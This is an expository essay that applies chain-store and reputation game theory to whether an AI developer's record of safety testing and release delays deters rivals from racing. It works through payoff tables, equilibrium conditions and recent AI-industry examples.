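# Does an AI developer's safety record deter rivals from racing? Reputation games and the evidence

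## The question, the chain-store game and what a safety record is

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and testing takes time that a competitor can use. Suppose one developer holds back a finished model for six weeks because a test turned up something worrying. A rival with a model of about the same strength can spend those weeks on its own tests, or it can cut its testing short, release early and take the customers. The developer has delayed models before, publishes its test results, and once kept a model off the market altogether. Does that history change what the rival decides?

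Economists have studied a similar question, called entry deterrence, for decades. A firm already in a market, the incumbent, wants to keep out entrants, the firms deciding whether to come in. It cuts prices so far that early entrants lose money. The incumbent loses money too, but later entrants see what happened and stay away, and it earns back its losses. In the AI version, the developer with the safety record is the incumbent and its rival is the entrant. If AI developers behave like these firms, the time and money a developer spends on safety might lead rivals to hold back from racing. Racing here means bringing forward a training run or a release by cutting the time or money spent on safety work. Whether the comparison holds depends on the details of the original theory.

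### One market, one entrant

The simplest version has one market and one entrant, and nobody expects the situation to come up again. In an example from Rasmusen (2005), a textbook chapter titled *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, the incumbent earns 300 as a monopolist, and entering the market costs the entrant 10. If the incumbent accommodates the entrant, the two firms split the 100 that the market yields. If the incumbent fights by slashing its price, the market yields nothing.

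| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent accommodates | 40 | 50 |

The incumbent would like the entrant to believe that it will fight, because the entrant would then stay out and get 0 rather than enter and lose 10. But the entrant moves first, and once it is in, the incumbent gets 50 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting, so it shares. The entrant can work this out in advance, so it enters and gets 40. Chicago School economists, including McGee in 1958, had already attacked the idea of predatory price wars on the ground that a price war hurts the incumbent more than sharing the market does.

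The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning this because the entrant never tests it. Game theorists rule out the second equilibrium, which rests on an empty threat, by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must be its best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The plan to fight fails this requirement because fighting is not the incumbent's best choice once the entrant has come in. It would pass only if the incumbent could bind itself beforehand, and Rasmusen points out that an incumbent that had visibly done so would never need to fight.

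### Twenty markets in a row

A model with a single market leaves out the main reason for fighting an entrant, which is to deter other entrants. Real firms seem to take this into account. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, price wars broke out with Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) suggest that these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City.

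The economist Reinhard Selten built a game to examine the idea in *The chain store paradox* (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. As Trockel (1986) explains in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, everyone immediately learns each decision and the chain store's response, so each competitor knows the complete history when its turn comes. The chain store wants the largest total profit over all 20 towns.

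Fighting early competitors looks profitable for the chain store. On the payoff scale that Trockel uses, the store earns 5 in a town without a competitor, 2 in a town it shares and 0 in a town with a price war. Sharing all 20 towns earns it 40. If it instead fights the first seven competitors and scares off the next nine, it has 45 after 16 towns, with four still to come.

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last town. In the twentieth town, there are no later competitors to deter, so the two firms are in the same position as in the one-market game, whatever happened in the other 19. The competitor enters and the store accommodates. In the nineteenth town, a fight could only influence competitor 20, who will enter regardless. Fighting would therefore cost the store money and deter no one, so the store accommodates, and competitor 19, who can follow this reasoning, enters. The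 same argument applies to the eighteenth town, and Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, carries it back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters, the store accommodates each one, and what happened in earlier towns affects no one's decision.

Hardly anyone finds that believable. In the 2024 MIT lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky imagines 1,000 entrants, the first 100 of whom have entered and been fought. Entrant 101 must now decide what to do. The backward argument predicts accommodation, but it has just been wrong 100 times in a row. Selten concluded that the logic is clear but that well-informed people still would not follow it, so explaining their behaviour requires some theory of limited rationality. In the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten also asked readers not to mistake the story for a model of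 a real situation. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI developers has to show that the conditions carry over.

The backward argument depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that everybody knows which market is the last. AI developers have no agreed final model, so the argument has no last round to start from. When the rounds never end and firms care enough about the future, Rasmusen explains, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium, a result known as the folk theorem. Reputation can then matter, but that is only one of many possible outcomes. If firms care very little about the future, the endless game is close to the one-market game. A developer that thinks the next release will settle the contest is in a similar position.

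The other condition is that everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs for certain. Kreps and Wilson (1982) dropped this condition in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and found that a slight suspicion that the incumbent likes to fight can restore deterrence. Milgrom and Roberts also dropped it in a companion article.

### Types, beliefs and reputation

Game theorists model a suspicion of that sort by giving each player a type, a fixed set of preferences that only the player knows and that others must infer from its conduct. Two types of incumbent are enough here. The sane type has the payoffs in the table and accepts a loss now only for a larger gain later. The always-fight type fights every entrant, however much it loses. Entrants start with a prior, the probability they give to the always-fight type before they have seen anything, and revise it as the incumbent acts. The incumbent's reputation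 is the current value of that probability. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can also cover esteem or popularity.

Observers revise an incumbent's reputation by Bayes' rule. If ten of 100 incumbents that look alike from outside are always-fight types, the prior is 10 percent. If a sane incumbent fights one entrant in three, then when entrants arrive, all ten always-fight types fight and so do 30 of the 90 sane incumbents. Ten of the 40 incumbents that fight are always-fight types, so a fight raises an incumbent's reputation from 10 to 25 percent. Accommodating would reduce it to zero, because the always-fight type never accommodates.

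Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, write the same update as a formula. If φ is the reputation before a fight and *q* is the probability that a sane incumbent fights, the reputation afterwards is

φ / (φ + *q*(1 − φ)).

If φ is 0.1 and *q* is one third, the reputation rises to 0.25. If *q* is 1, so that sane incumbents always fight as well, the reputation stays at 0.1. An act changes beliefs only to the extent that the types differ in how often they do it. If careful and careless developers both run a test because customers insist on it, a rival can't use that part of a safety record to tell which type it is facing.

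With the payoffs in the table, an entrant gains 40 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 10 if it fights. The entrant stays out only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 80 percent, the point at which it breaks even (0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10). An incumbent with a reputation of 25 percent therefore deters entry only if entrants also expect the sane type to fight most of the time.

What entrants should believe after a fight depends on how often a sane incumbent fights, which in turn depends on what entrants will believe. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player does its best from every point onward given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

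The last clause is needed because the rule sometimes gives no answer. Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that when an act has probability zero in equilibrium, updating on it means dividing by zero. The modeller then has to supply a belief, and the choice can determine which equilibria survive. Kreps and Wilson, who use a related but slightly stricter equilibrium concept, assume that entrants take any accommodation as proof of a sane incumbent and never change their minds afterwards. The same difficulty could arise if a developer that had tested every model for years released one untested. Rivals who had thought this impossible would have no rule for deciding whether it was a lapse or a sign of what the developer was really like.

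### What goes into a safety record, and who reads it

In the chain-store game, the store either fights or accommodates each entrant, and everyone sees its choice immediately. A developer's safety record is the visible history of what it did before releasing its models, and it is much less clear-cut. It consists mainly of tests, published reports, delays and withheld releases.

Outsiders cannot see a test unless somebody publishes the result. Reporting a danger takes work, which according to Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, includes having the finding independently validated, removing details that an attacker could use, and coordinating with others. Delaying a model for safety costs revenue, but outsiders notice the delay only if they knew roughly when to expect the model, and a delay caused by a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product can look the same.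 Withholding a model altogether probably costs the most, but outsiders cannot see it until the developer announces it, which also reveals that the model exists.

Different groups see different parts of a developer's safety record. Its staff see the most, including unpublished tests and arguments over release dates, and they can quit over what they see. Regulators see the information they receive under the law or a voluntary agreement, some of it confidential. Customers see the released product and its documentation, and mostly want to know whether it will work safely for them rather than whether it endangers the public. Rivals have the public documents, the product and whatever gossip reaches them.

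So a developer may build its record for one audience while another draws conclusions from it. Careful testing that attracts hospitals and banks as customers can pay for itself even if no rival changes its behavior. A rival can also infer less from such testing, since a developer with no special concern for safety would have had reason to do the same.

### Deterrence, reassurance and pursuit

Suppose that the rival has read the record and believes it. It could still react in quite different ways.

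The effect in the chain-store story is deterrence, meaning that the rival doesn't race because it expects the developer to respond in a way that harms it. The developer might immediately release the model it was withholding, at a price the rival cannot match. A six-week delay does not itself harm the rival, so deterrence works only if the rival infers from the developer's past conduct that racing would provoke a harmful response.

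Reassurance rests on the opposite expectation, that the developer will not overtake a rival that holds back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, further development raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out every firm's profits. When that risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. A history of delays could then matter as evidence that the developer will stop again.

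Deterrence and reassurance would look alike from outside, since the rival slows down in either case. But the developer has to seem ready to retaliate to deter a rival and unlikely to jump ahead to reassure one, so a safety record that serves one purpose well may serve the other badly.

With pursuit, the rival speeds up because a safety act suggests that the developer has made progress. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch their systems. Defenders learned that they had work to do, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's analysis, the confirmed danger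 makes rushing less attractive to a rival, but the hint of progress makes catching up more valuable, and the rival's choice depends on which effect is stronger.

The episode also shows how hard these effects are to observe. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI widened its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work, but that programme had been running since February. Anthropic had also published benchmark results alongside its warning, so a competitor could see much of the progress without inferring it from the safety measures. Ding concedes that the public record cannot establish whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response.

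## Theory: how a reputation for fighting deters entry

Of the reactions described so far, deterrence has the oldest and most detailed theory. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when a sane incumbent will lose money on a fight to pass for an always-fight type, and when this will keep entrants out. Both depend on a few payoffs and probabilities. Applying the theory to a safety record instead of a price war requires finding a counterpart for each of them.

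### Two periods and one entrant

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole explain the mechanism with a two-period game in which both firms start in the market. Only the incumbent makes a choice in the first period, to fight or accommodate, and only the entrant makes one in the second, to stay or leave. A sane incumbent won't fight in the second period, because there is nobody left to deter. So the entrant wants to stay if the incumbent is sane and leave if it is the type that always fights.

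| What happens in a period | Sane incumbent's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The firms share the market | D₁ | D₂ |
| The incumbent fights | P₁ | P₂ |
| The entrant has left | M₁ | 0 |

D, P and M stand for duopoly, predation and monopoly. A sane incumbent prefers monopoly to sharing the market, and sharing to fighting (M₁ > D₁ > P₁). The entrant makes money if the incumbent shares the market and loses money if it fights (D₂ > 0 > P₂).

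For a sane incumbent, fighting in the first period costs D₁ − P₁. If the entrant then leaves, the incumbent gains M₁ − D₁ in the second period. That gain comes later, so we multiply it by a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of next period's profit. Passing for an always-fight type can pay only if

δ(M₁ − D₁) > D₁ − P₁.

In the single-market example from the previous section (monopoly 300, sharing 50, a price war 0), a fight costs the incumbent 50 now and monopoly adds 250 next period, so the inequality holds whenever δ is above 0.2. The incumbent would be tempted to fight unless it cared very little about next period.

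If the inequality fails, the sane incumbent accommodates and the always-fight type fights. The entrant learns from the first move which type it faces, so it stays after an accommodation and leaves after a fight. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. A fight would completely convince the entrant that it faces the always-fight type, but the sane type would lose more by fighting than it could ever gain.

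If the inequality holds, the outcome depends on the entrant's prior. An entrant that gives probability φ to the always-fight type expects φP₂ + (1 − φ)D₂ from staying, so it leaves when φ is above D₂/(D₂ − P₂). Dilmé and Kolb write the same cutoff as *k*/(*c* + *k*), where *k* is the entrant's gain in a shared market and *c* its loss in a fight. If the prior is already above the cutoff, the sane incumbent always fights. This is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that both types do the same thing. The entrant learns nothing from the fight and leaves because it was already pessimistic. The sane incumbent still has to fight, because accommodating would reveal that it is sane.

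### Fighting some of the time

With a low prior, neither of these patterns is an equilibrium. Suppose D₂ is 1 and P₂ is −1, so the entrant leaves only if it thinks the incumbent is more likely than not to be the always-fight type. Suppose also that its prior for that type is 20 percent. If sane incumbents always fought, a fight would leave the entrant's estimate at 20 percent. The entrant would stay, and a sane incumbent would have wasted its money by fighting. If sane incumbents never fought, a fight would convince the entrant that it faced the always-fight type, and it would leave, so every sane incumbent would want to fight.

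The sane incumbent must fight some of the time, just often enough that a fight leaves the entrant believing there is exactly a 50 percent chance it faces an always-fight type. At that belief, staying and leaving are worth the same to the entrant. Suppose that of 100 incumbents, 20 are always-fight types and 80 are sane. If a quarter of the sane ones fight, an entrant that meets a fight is equally likely to face one of the 20 sane fighters or one of the 20 always-fight types. The sane type therefore fights with probability 0.25. The general formula for this probability is φ(−P₂)/((1 − φ)D₂).

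The entrant also has to randomise, because every sane incumbent would fight if the entrant always left after a fight, and none would if it never left. It leaves after a fight with probability (D₁ − P₁)/(δ(M₁ − D₁)), which makes the sane incumbent indifferent between fighting and not fighting. With the incumbent's payoffs from the single-market example and δ at 0.9, this probability is about 22 percent. Out of 100 entrants, 40 meet a fight, and about nine of those leave.

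The entrant's doubt leads to some fights and some exits, but the sane incumbent earns on average what it would earn if everyone knew it was sane, because it is indifferent between fighting and accommodating. In this example, that is 95 over the two periods. A small doubt raises the sane incumbent's profit only when it faces more entrants.

### A long line of entrants

Kreps and Wilson have one incumbent face a series of entrants, as in Selten's game. They measure the sane incumbent's payoffs in units of what a fight costs it. It gets *a* if an entrant stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights, with *a* greater than 1. An entrant gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the incumbent shares the market and *b* − 1 if the incumbent fights, with *b* between 0 and 1. Entering is therefore worth *b* minus the chance of a fight, so an entrant breaks even when that chance equals *b*. On this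 scale, the single-market example has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.8.

Their always-fight type gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accommodating, so fighting is its best response to entry, not a rule it follows blindly. Kreps and Wilson also number entrants backwards, so entrant 1 moves last and entrant *n* moves when *n* entrants remain, including itself.

The main result is that, with *n* entrants left, an entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above *b*ⁿ and enters if it is below.

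We can see why by working backward from the last entrant. A sane incumbent won't fight it, so the chance of a fight equals the incumbent's reputation φ, and the entrant stays out if φ is above *b*. Now suppose φ is below *b* when the second-to-last entrant arrives. If the sane incumbent always fought this entrant, its reputation would stay at φ after a fight, and the last entrant would come in anyway, so the fight would achieve nothing. The sane incumbent therefore fights only often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to *b*, where the last entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out.

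By the updating formula in the previous section, the reputation after a fight is φ, the reputation before it, divided by the total chance of a fight. For the new reputation to equal *b*, the chance of a fight must be φ/*b*. The next-to-last entrant stays out if φ/*b* is above *b*, which means φ is above *b*². With three entrants left, a fight has to raise the reputation to *b*², so the chance of a fight is φ/*b*² and the threshold is *b*³. Each extra entrant multiplies the threshold by *b*.

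Suppose *b* is 1/2 and the prior is 1 percent. With seven entrants left, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8 percent. The prior is above that, so the entrant stays out. With six left, the threshold is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, and the entrant comes in. So nobody enters while seven or more entrants remain. If there are 100 entrants, the first 94 stay out and a sane incumbent earns 94*a*. In Selten's version, where everyone knows the incumbent is sane, it earns nothing on this scale.

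The rule makes it easy to work out how long the line must be for other values.

| Entrant's break-even chance of a fight (*b*) | Prior 10% | Prior 1% | Prior 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 21 | 31 |

Each cell gives the smallest number of remaining entrants at which the next one stays out. When *b* is one half, making the prior ten times smaller raises that number by only about three. The entrant's own prospects matter much more. At *b* = 0.8, where entry is lucrative and a fight does comparatively little damage, deterrence at a prior of 1 percent requires 21 remaining entrants, so a chain with 20 towns would not deter even its first competitor.

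Early in this game, nobody enters, so nobody fights, and the incumbent's reputation stays at 1 percent. The entrants are still 99 percent sure that they face a sane firm, but they stay out because they expect even a sane firm to fight to preserve their 1 percent doubt. An outsider would find no fights on record, just as in a market that nobody had ever thought of entering.

### How deterrence runs out

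Accommodating an early entrant would invite dozens of others, but the sane incumbent has less reason to protect its reputation once only a few potential entrants remain.

In the example with a 1 percent prior, a sane incumbent would first become less than certain to fight when seven entrants are left. The total chance of a fight is still 64 percent, so the entrant stays out. With six left, the chance falls to 32 percent, below the break-even level of 50 percent, and the entrant comes in. A sane incumbent then gives way about 69 percent of the time. If it does, its reputation drops to zero and the remaining five all enter.

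If the incumbent fights instead, its reputation rises to the next entrant's threshold, about 3.1 percent. That entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*. The incumbent gains *a* if the entrant stays out, so its expected gain is 1, which equals what it lost by fighting. If the entrant comes in and the incumbent fights again, the reputation doubles to 6.25 percent. It keeps doubling with each consecutive entry and fight until it reaches 50 percent for the last entrant. So the incumbent's reputation grows only in the last rounds, when few markets are left in which to use it.

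The length of this closing phase depends on the prior and on *b*, but not on the initial number of entrants. Wolitzky states the general result that entrants stay out until a fixed number of rounds from the end, so in a long enough game the incumbent earns close to the monopoly profit per round. This holds for any positive amount of doubt, but with no doubt the average profit falls to the shared-market level.

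### When fighting hurts every sensible incumbent

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain deterrence without supposing, as Kreps and Wilson did, that some firms like price wars. In their model, every profit-maximising incumbent loses money by fighting, but some lose more than others, and only the incumbent knows how much it would lose. Entrants also think there is a small probability, roughly ε, that the incumbent follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone, and another small probability that it always shares the market. A firm might follow such a rule because its managers have their own aims, because it committed itself in advance, or because these markets are part of a larger contest.

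Because incumbents differ in what a fight costs them, nobody has to randomise. In each market, incumbents fight if their cost of fighting is below a cutoff and share the market otherwise. The cutoff falls as the last market approaches, so fewer incumbents fight. A firm's reputation is then what entrants have learned about its costs. If it has fought in one market, later entrants know that its cost of fighting is below that market's cutoff, or that it follows the rule.

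Entrants also differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and some may have such poor alternatives that they enter even though they expect a fight. The model can therefore produce fights early in the game, as real markets seem to, whereas Kreps and Wilson's early entrants all stay out. Fights should still be rare if the threat works. Entrants stay out more readily when they have better alternatives, fighting costs the incumbent less, ε is larger, and the incumbent is more patient.

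Milgrom and Roberts also put a limit on how many entrants will test an incumbent that always fights. Suppose that even the keenest entrant could earn elsewhere three quarters of what a shared market would bring. It will enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 25 percent. Each time the incumbent fights such an entrant, the probability that it follows the always-fight rule at least quadruples, which can't happen many times before the probability reaches 1. The incumbent faces at most four entrants if ε is one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million and fourteen if it is one in a billion, however many potential entrants there are.

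As ε shrinks towards zero with the number of entrants held fixed, the probability of a fight also falls to zero, so the sane incumbent's behaviour approaches what Selten predicted. The entrants' behaviour does not, because a fight, if one happened, would still deter the next entrant with a probability that does not shrink to zero.

### What the result depends on

Both models need the same five things to be true.

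1. Later entrants see every fight. Milgrom and Roberts argue that no reputation can form unless the players repeat their actions where others can observe them. A fight that later entrants never hear about is simply a loss. Kreps and Wilson's entrants also have no other source of information about the incumbent. When Dilmé and Kolb add outside news about its type, sufficiently informative news can prevent full deterrence however patient the incumbent is.

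2. A fight leaves the entrant worse off than staying away. It doesn't have to drive the entrant out of business, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, but it has to push the return below what the entrant could get elsewhere. It also has to come soon enough. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, let an entrant earn a normal profit for one period before the incumbent can react. If that one period covers the cost of entering, the entrant comes in, takes the profit and leaves when the fight begins. Their examples suggest that the lag can be long: when Vanguard entered American Airlines' route between Dallas–Fort Worth and Kansas City in January 1995, American responded about five months later.

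3. Enough entrants remain, and the incumbent cares enough about them. In Kreps and Wilson's model the threshold rule holds unchanged if δ is above 1/*a*, which is the two-period condition again. If δ is below 1/(*a* + 1), a sane incumbent gives way to the first entrant. In the single-market example these limits are 0.2 and about 0.17, so patience is a weak requirement where monopoly is very profitable.

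4. The incumbent survives to collect. Both models keep it in the game to the last market whatever it has spent on fighting. Suppose instead that a fight might ruin it, in the two-period game with the single-market payoffs and δ at 0.9. Even if a fight were certain to drive the entrant out, it would pay only while the risk of ruin stayed below about 65 percent. And if the entrant's product could make the incumbent's own worthless, there might be no later monopoly to fight for.

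5. Entrants have some doubt about the incumbent, and it is the right kind of doubt. A small chance that the incumbent always accommodates would change nothing, as Wolitzky notes.

The doubt required by the last condition need not be about the incumbent itself. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants, both of which may know that the incumbent is no predator. The incumbent, however, thinks there is a 50% chance that the second entrant doesn't know this. Fighting the first entrant costs the incumbent 0.2. If the second entrant is unsure, the fight keeps it out and brings the incumbent 1, but if it knows the truth, it enters anyway. On average the incumbent gains 0.3 by fighting, so it would fight, and the first entrant stays out even though it knows that sharing would suit the incumbent better.

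Choosing which doubt to assume is a more serious problem. Kreps and Wilson suspected that by choosing it cleverly "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes", and they added that game theory doesn't help with the choice. Wolitzky's lecture contains a partial answer, a theorem that Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989. A very patient incumbent facing a series of short-lived entrants earns close to the full deterrence payoff in every equilibrium, as long as the always-fight type is among the types the entrants suspect. Including that type still requires a separate argument.

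Fighting also deters entry only if entrants see it as a sign of strength. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium with two entrants, *b* = 1/2 and a prior of two thirds, in which even the incumbent that enjoys fighting accommodates the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They rule this out by requiring that a fight never make the incumbent look weaker than an accommodation would. That requirement seems reasonable for price wars, but it would need an argument for an act as ambiguous as delaying a model.

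If the game has no last round, an incumbent can deter entry without any doubt about its type. In the model of Rey and colleagues everyone knows all the payoffs, and in each period a new potential entrant may appear. Provided that one period of normal profit does not cover the cost of entering, there is an equilibrium in which every newcomer stays out for fear of a fight if

(D₁ − P₁)/(M₁ − D₁) ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

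With the single-market payoffs, this requires δ to be at least one sixth, the same limit as in Kreps and Wilson. But some of the payoffs that allow this equilibrium also allow one in which the incumbent accommodates. An entrant that expects the incumbent to accommodate later may stay in the market through a fight now, in which case the incumbent gains nothing by fighting. This version may suit AI developers better than a game with a fixed end, but its prediction often depends on what the firms expect of each other.

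### The same rival every time

In the classic story, an incumbent faces a series of different entrants, each of whom decides once whether to enter. Leading AI developers mostly face the same few competitors repeatedly. This difference doesn't matter in Kreps and Wilson's basic model, where one entrant with many chances to enter behaves just like many entrants with one chance each. It does matter if the entrant, like the incumbent, might have a hidden type.

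Kreps and Wilson analyze a version in which the entrant might want the market so much that it enters even when a fight is certain. An entrant that would rather avoid a fight now has a reason to keep entering, because the incumbent may mistake it for the keen type and give way. Both firms lose money in every round of fighting. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, as in a game of chicken, though a firm that is only bluffing eventually gives in.

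Which player has the advantage depends on both players' reputations. Let φ be the probability that the incumbent is an always-fight type and γ the probability that nothing will deter the entrant. In the continuous-time version of the game, a sane incumbent has the advantage if γ is below φ raised to the power *b*/((1 − *b*)*a*). With *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.8, the exponent is 0.8, so a sane incumbent with φ = 10 percent has the advantage if γ is below about 16 percent. If γ is higher, it expects to earn no more than if everyone knew it was sane. Even at γ = 5 percent, it expects only about 68 percent of the monopoly income it would keep if the entrant were certain to be deterrable.

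Wolitzky describes a further difficulty when the rival looks ahead. By fighting repeatedly, an incumbent can convince the rival that it will keep fighting as long as the rival keeps entering. But it cannot show what it would do if the rival backed down, because the rival hasn't yet done so. A rival that fears even worse treatment after backing down may never do it. Two equally patient players can do badly even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky cites a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas about a game in which both players earn 1 if both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise. Although each player has a small chance of being a type that always chooses that action, in some equilibria both earn almost nothing.

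## Theory: whether safety spending can do the work of fighting

A price war deters later entrants because they fear losing money as the earlier entrant did. Safety spending costs a developer money, just as a price war costs the incumbent, but it imposes no loss on the rival.

### What a delay does to the rival

In the single-market example, the entrant earns 40 if the incumbent shares the market and loses 10 if it fights. Suppose the incumbent instead closes its shop for the period to inspect the stock. The entrant could then earn up to the full monopoly income of 300, minus its entry cost of 10. If the entrant puts the chance of a closure at 50 percent and otherwise expects to share the market, it expects to earn up to 165 by entering. If it is certain of a closure, it expects up to 290, so a reputation for closing attracts entrants.

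A safety delay rarely goes that far, because the developer keeps selling its earlier models. Testing that causes no delay doesn't change the rival's income. But neither gives the rival a reason to stay away. The comparison with the chain store has other weaknesses.

| In the chain-store models | With a safety record | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A fight costs the incumbent money | Tests and delays cost the developer money, though tests can also win customers | Mostly |
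| A fight costs the entrant money | Tests cost the rival nothing, and a delay may earn it money | No |
| Later entrants see every fight | Rivals see what the developer publishes and what they can guess from release dates | Partly |
| In the basic game, only the incumbent has a reputation | Rivals are few, come back every round and have reputations of their own | No |
| The incumbent keeps its place to the end | A rival's better model may take most of its customers | Not always |
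| The always-fight type is dangerous to compete with | A developer that always tests is harmless to race against | No |

The most important difference between safety spending and fighting is that the spending does not harm the rival, so a rival could be completely sure of the developer's type and still have nothing to fear.

### When the rival's belief matters

The rival might still hold back if it expects the developer to do the same. Let μ be the probability the rival assigns to the developer holding back. The rival's payoff depends on what both of them do.

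| | Developer holds back | Developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | R | S |
| Rival races | T | P |

Suppose the rival believes the developer will hold back with probability μ. Holding back is then worth μR + (1 − μ)S to the rival, and racing is worth μT + (1 − μ)P, where R and T are the rival's payoffs from holding back and from racing if the developer holds back, and S and P are the corresponding payoffs if the developer races. Racing is normally the better reply to a developer that races, so P > S. The rival's choice then depends on how T compares with R.

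If T > R, racing is also the better reply to a developer that holds back, so the rival will race whatever it believes the developer will do. If both sides would still prefer that neither raced, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If R > T, the rival wants to do whatever the developer does, and it holds back once

μ > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)).

If both sides also like mutual restraint best, game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will turn up.

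If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. A rival that is 60 percent sure the developer will hold back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70 percent it expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. In this case, a safety record could change the rival's choice by reassuring it that the developer will hold back.

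If T rises to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the rival always races. Even if the rival is certain that the developer will hold back, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. A better safety record makes racing more profitable, since racing earns the rival 5 against a developer that holds back and only 2 against one that races.

Real developers can also race a little less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' account of the model, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. This effect doesn't require punishment. But it assumes a convincing commitment, and a record of past delays is only evidence about what the developer will do next.

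### Where a penalty could come from

Suppose racing carries a penalty *k* for the rival, whatever the developer does. With T at 5, the rival's payoffs from racing become 5 − *k* and 2 − *k*. The rival still always races if *k* is below 1, and it always holds back if *k* is above 2. The developer's record can change the rival's decision only when *k* is between 1 and 2. In that range, the rival holds back if μ is above 2 − *k*, so with a penalty of 1.5 it holds back if μ is above 50 percent.

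Customers could impose such a cost by refusing to buy models that nobody has tested properly. Enough of them would have to care, and they would need some way to identify untested models, since they can seldom tell from the product itself. They would also have to refuse early, because a rival that can sell an untested model for six months and then obtain the certificate loses very little, much like the entrant that takes one period of profit before the incumbent reacts. The developer's example might teach customers to ask for tests. Once they do, though, they would penalise the rival even if the developer stopped testing, so the developer's reputation would no longer be what deters the rival.

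A regulator could turn the developer's practice into a legal standard. The law would have to apply to the rival wherever it is based, and the regulator would have to be able to detect a breach. If it catches half of all offenders, the fine must be twice as large as the one that would deter if every offender were caught. A common standard also raises the rival's μ because it binds the developer too. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda similarly explain that AI companies sometimes ask for regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

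The developer could also threaten to speed up if the rival races, which is the closest counterpart to a price war. This threat lowers T but doesn't change P, because a developer that is already racing cannot respond further. If speeding up would reduce the rival's payoff by 2, T falls from 5 to 3, as in the first example, and the threshold is again two thirds.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when such a threat can restrain two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If only one of them accelerates, the cautious one still finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of

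*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. If each country decides only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *g* is greater than *c*.

In the repeated version, each round passes without AGI with probability *p*. In such a round, each country earns C if both hold back and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other one ever does. The threat keeps both of them back if

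*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(C − D) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the truce, and the right side is what it gains from a head start. With *g* = 2, *c* = 1, C = 1, D = 0.5, F = 1.5 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, the two sides are 5.5 and 1.1, so the truce holds. At 80 percent, they are about 1.1 and 1.8, so it fails. The break-even point is 50 percent. The threat therefore deters less as AGI gets closer. It also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, as Abraham and colleagues point out.

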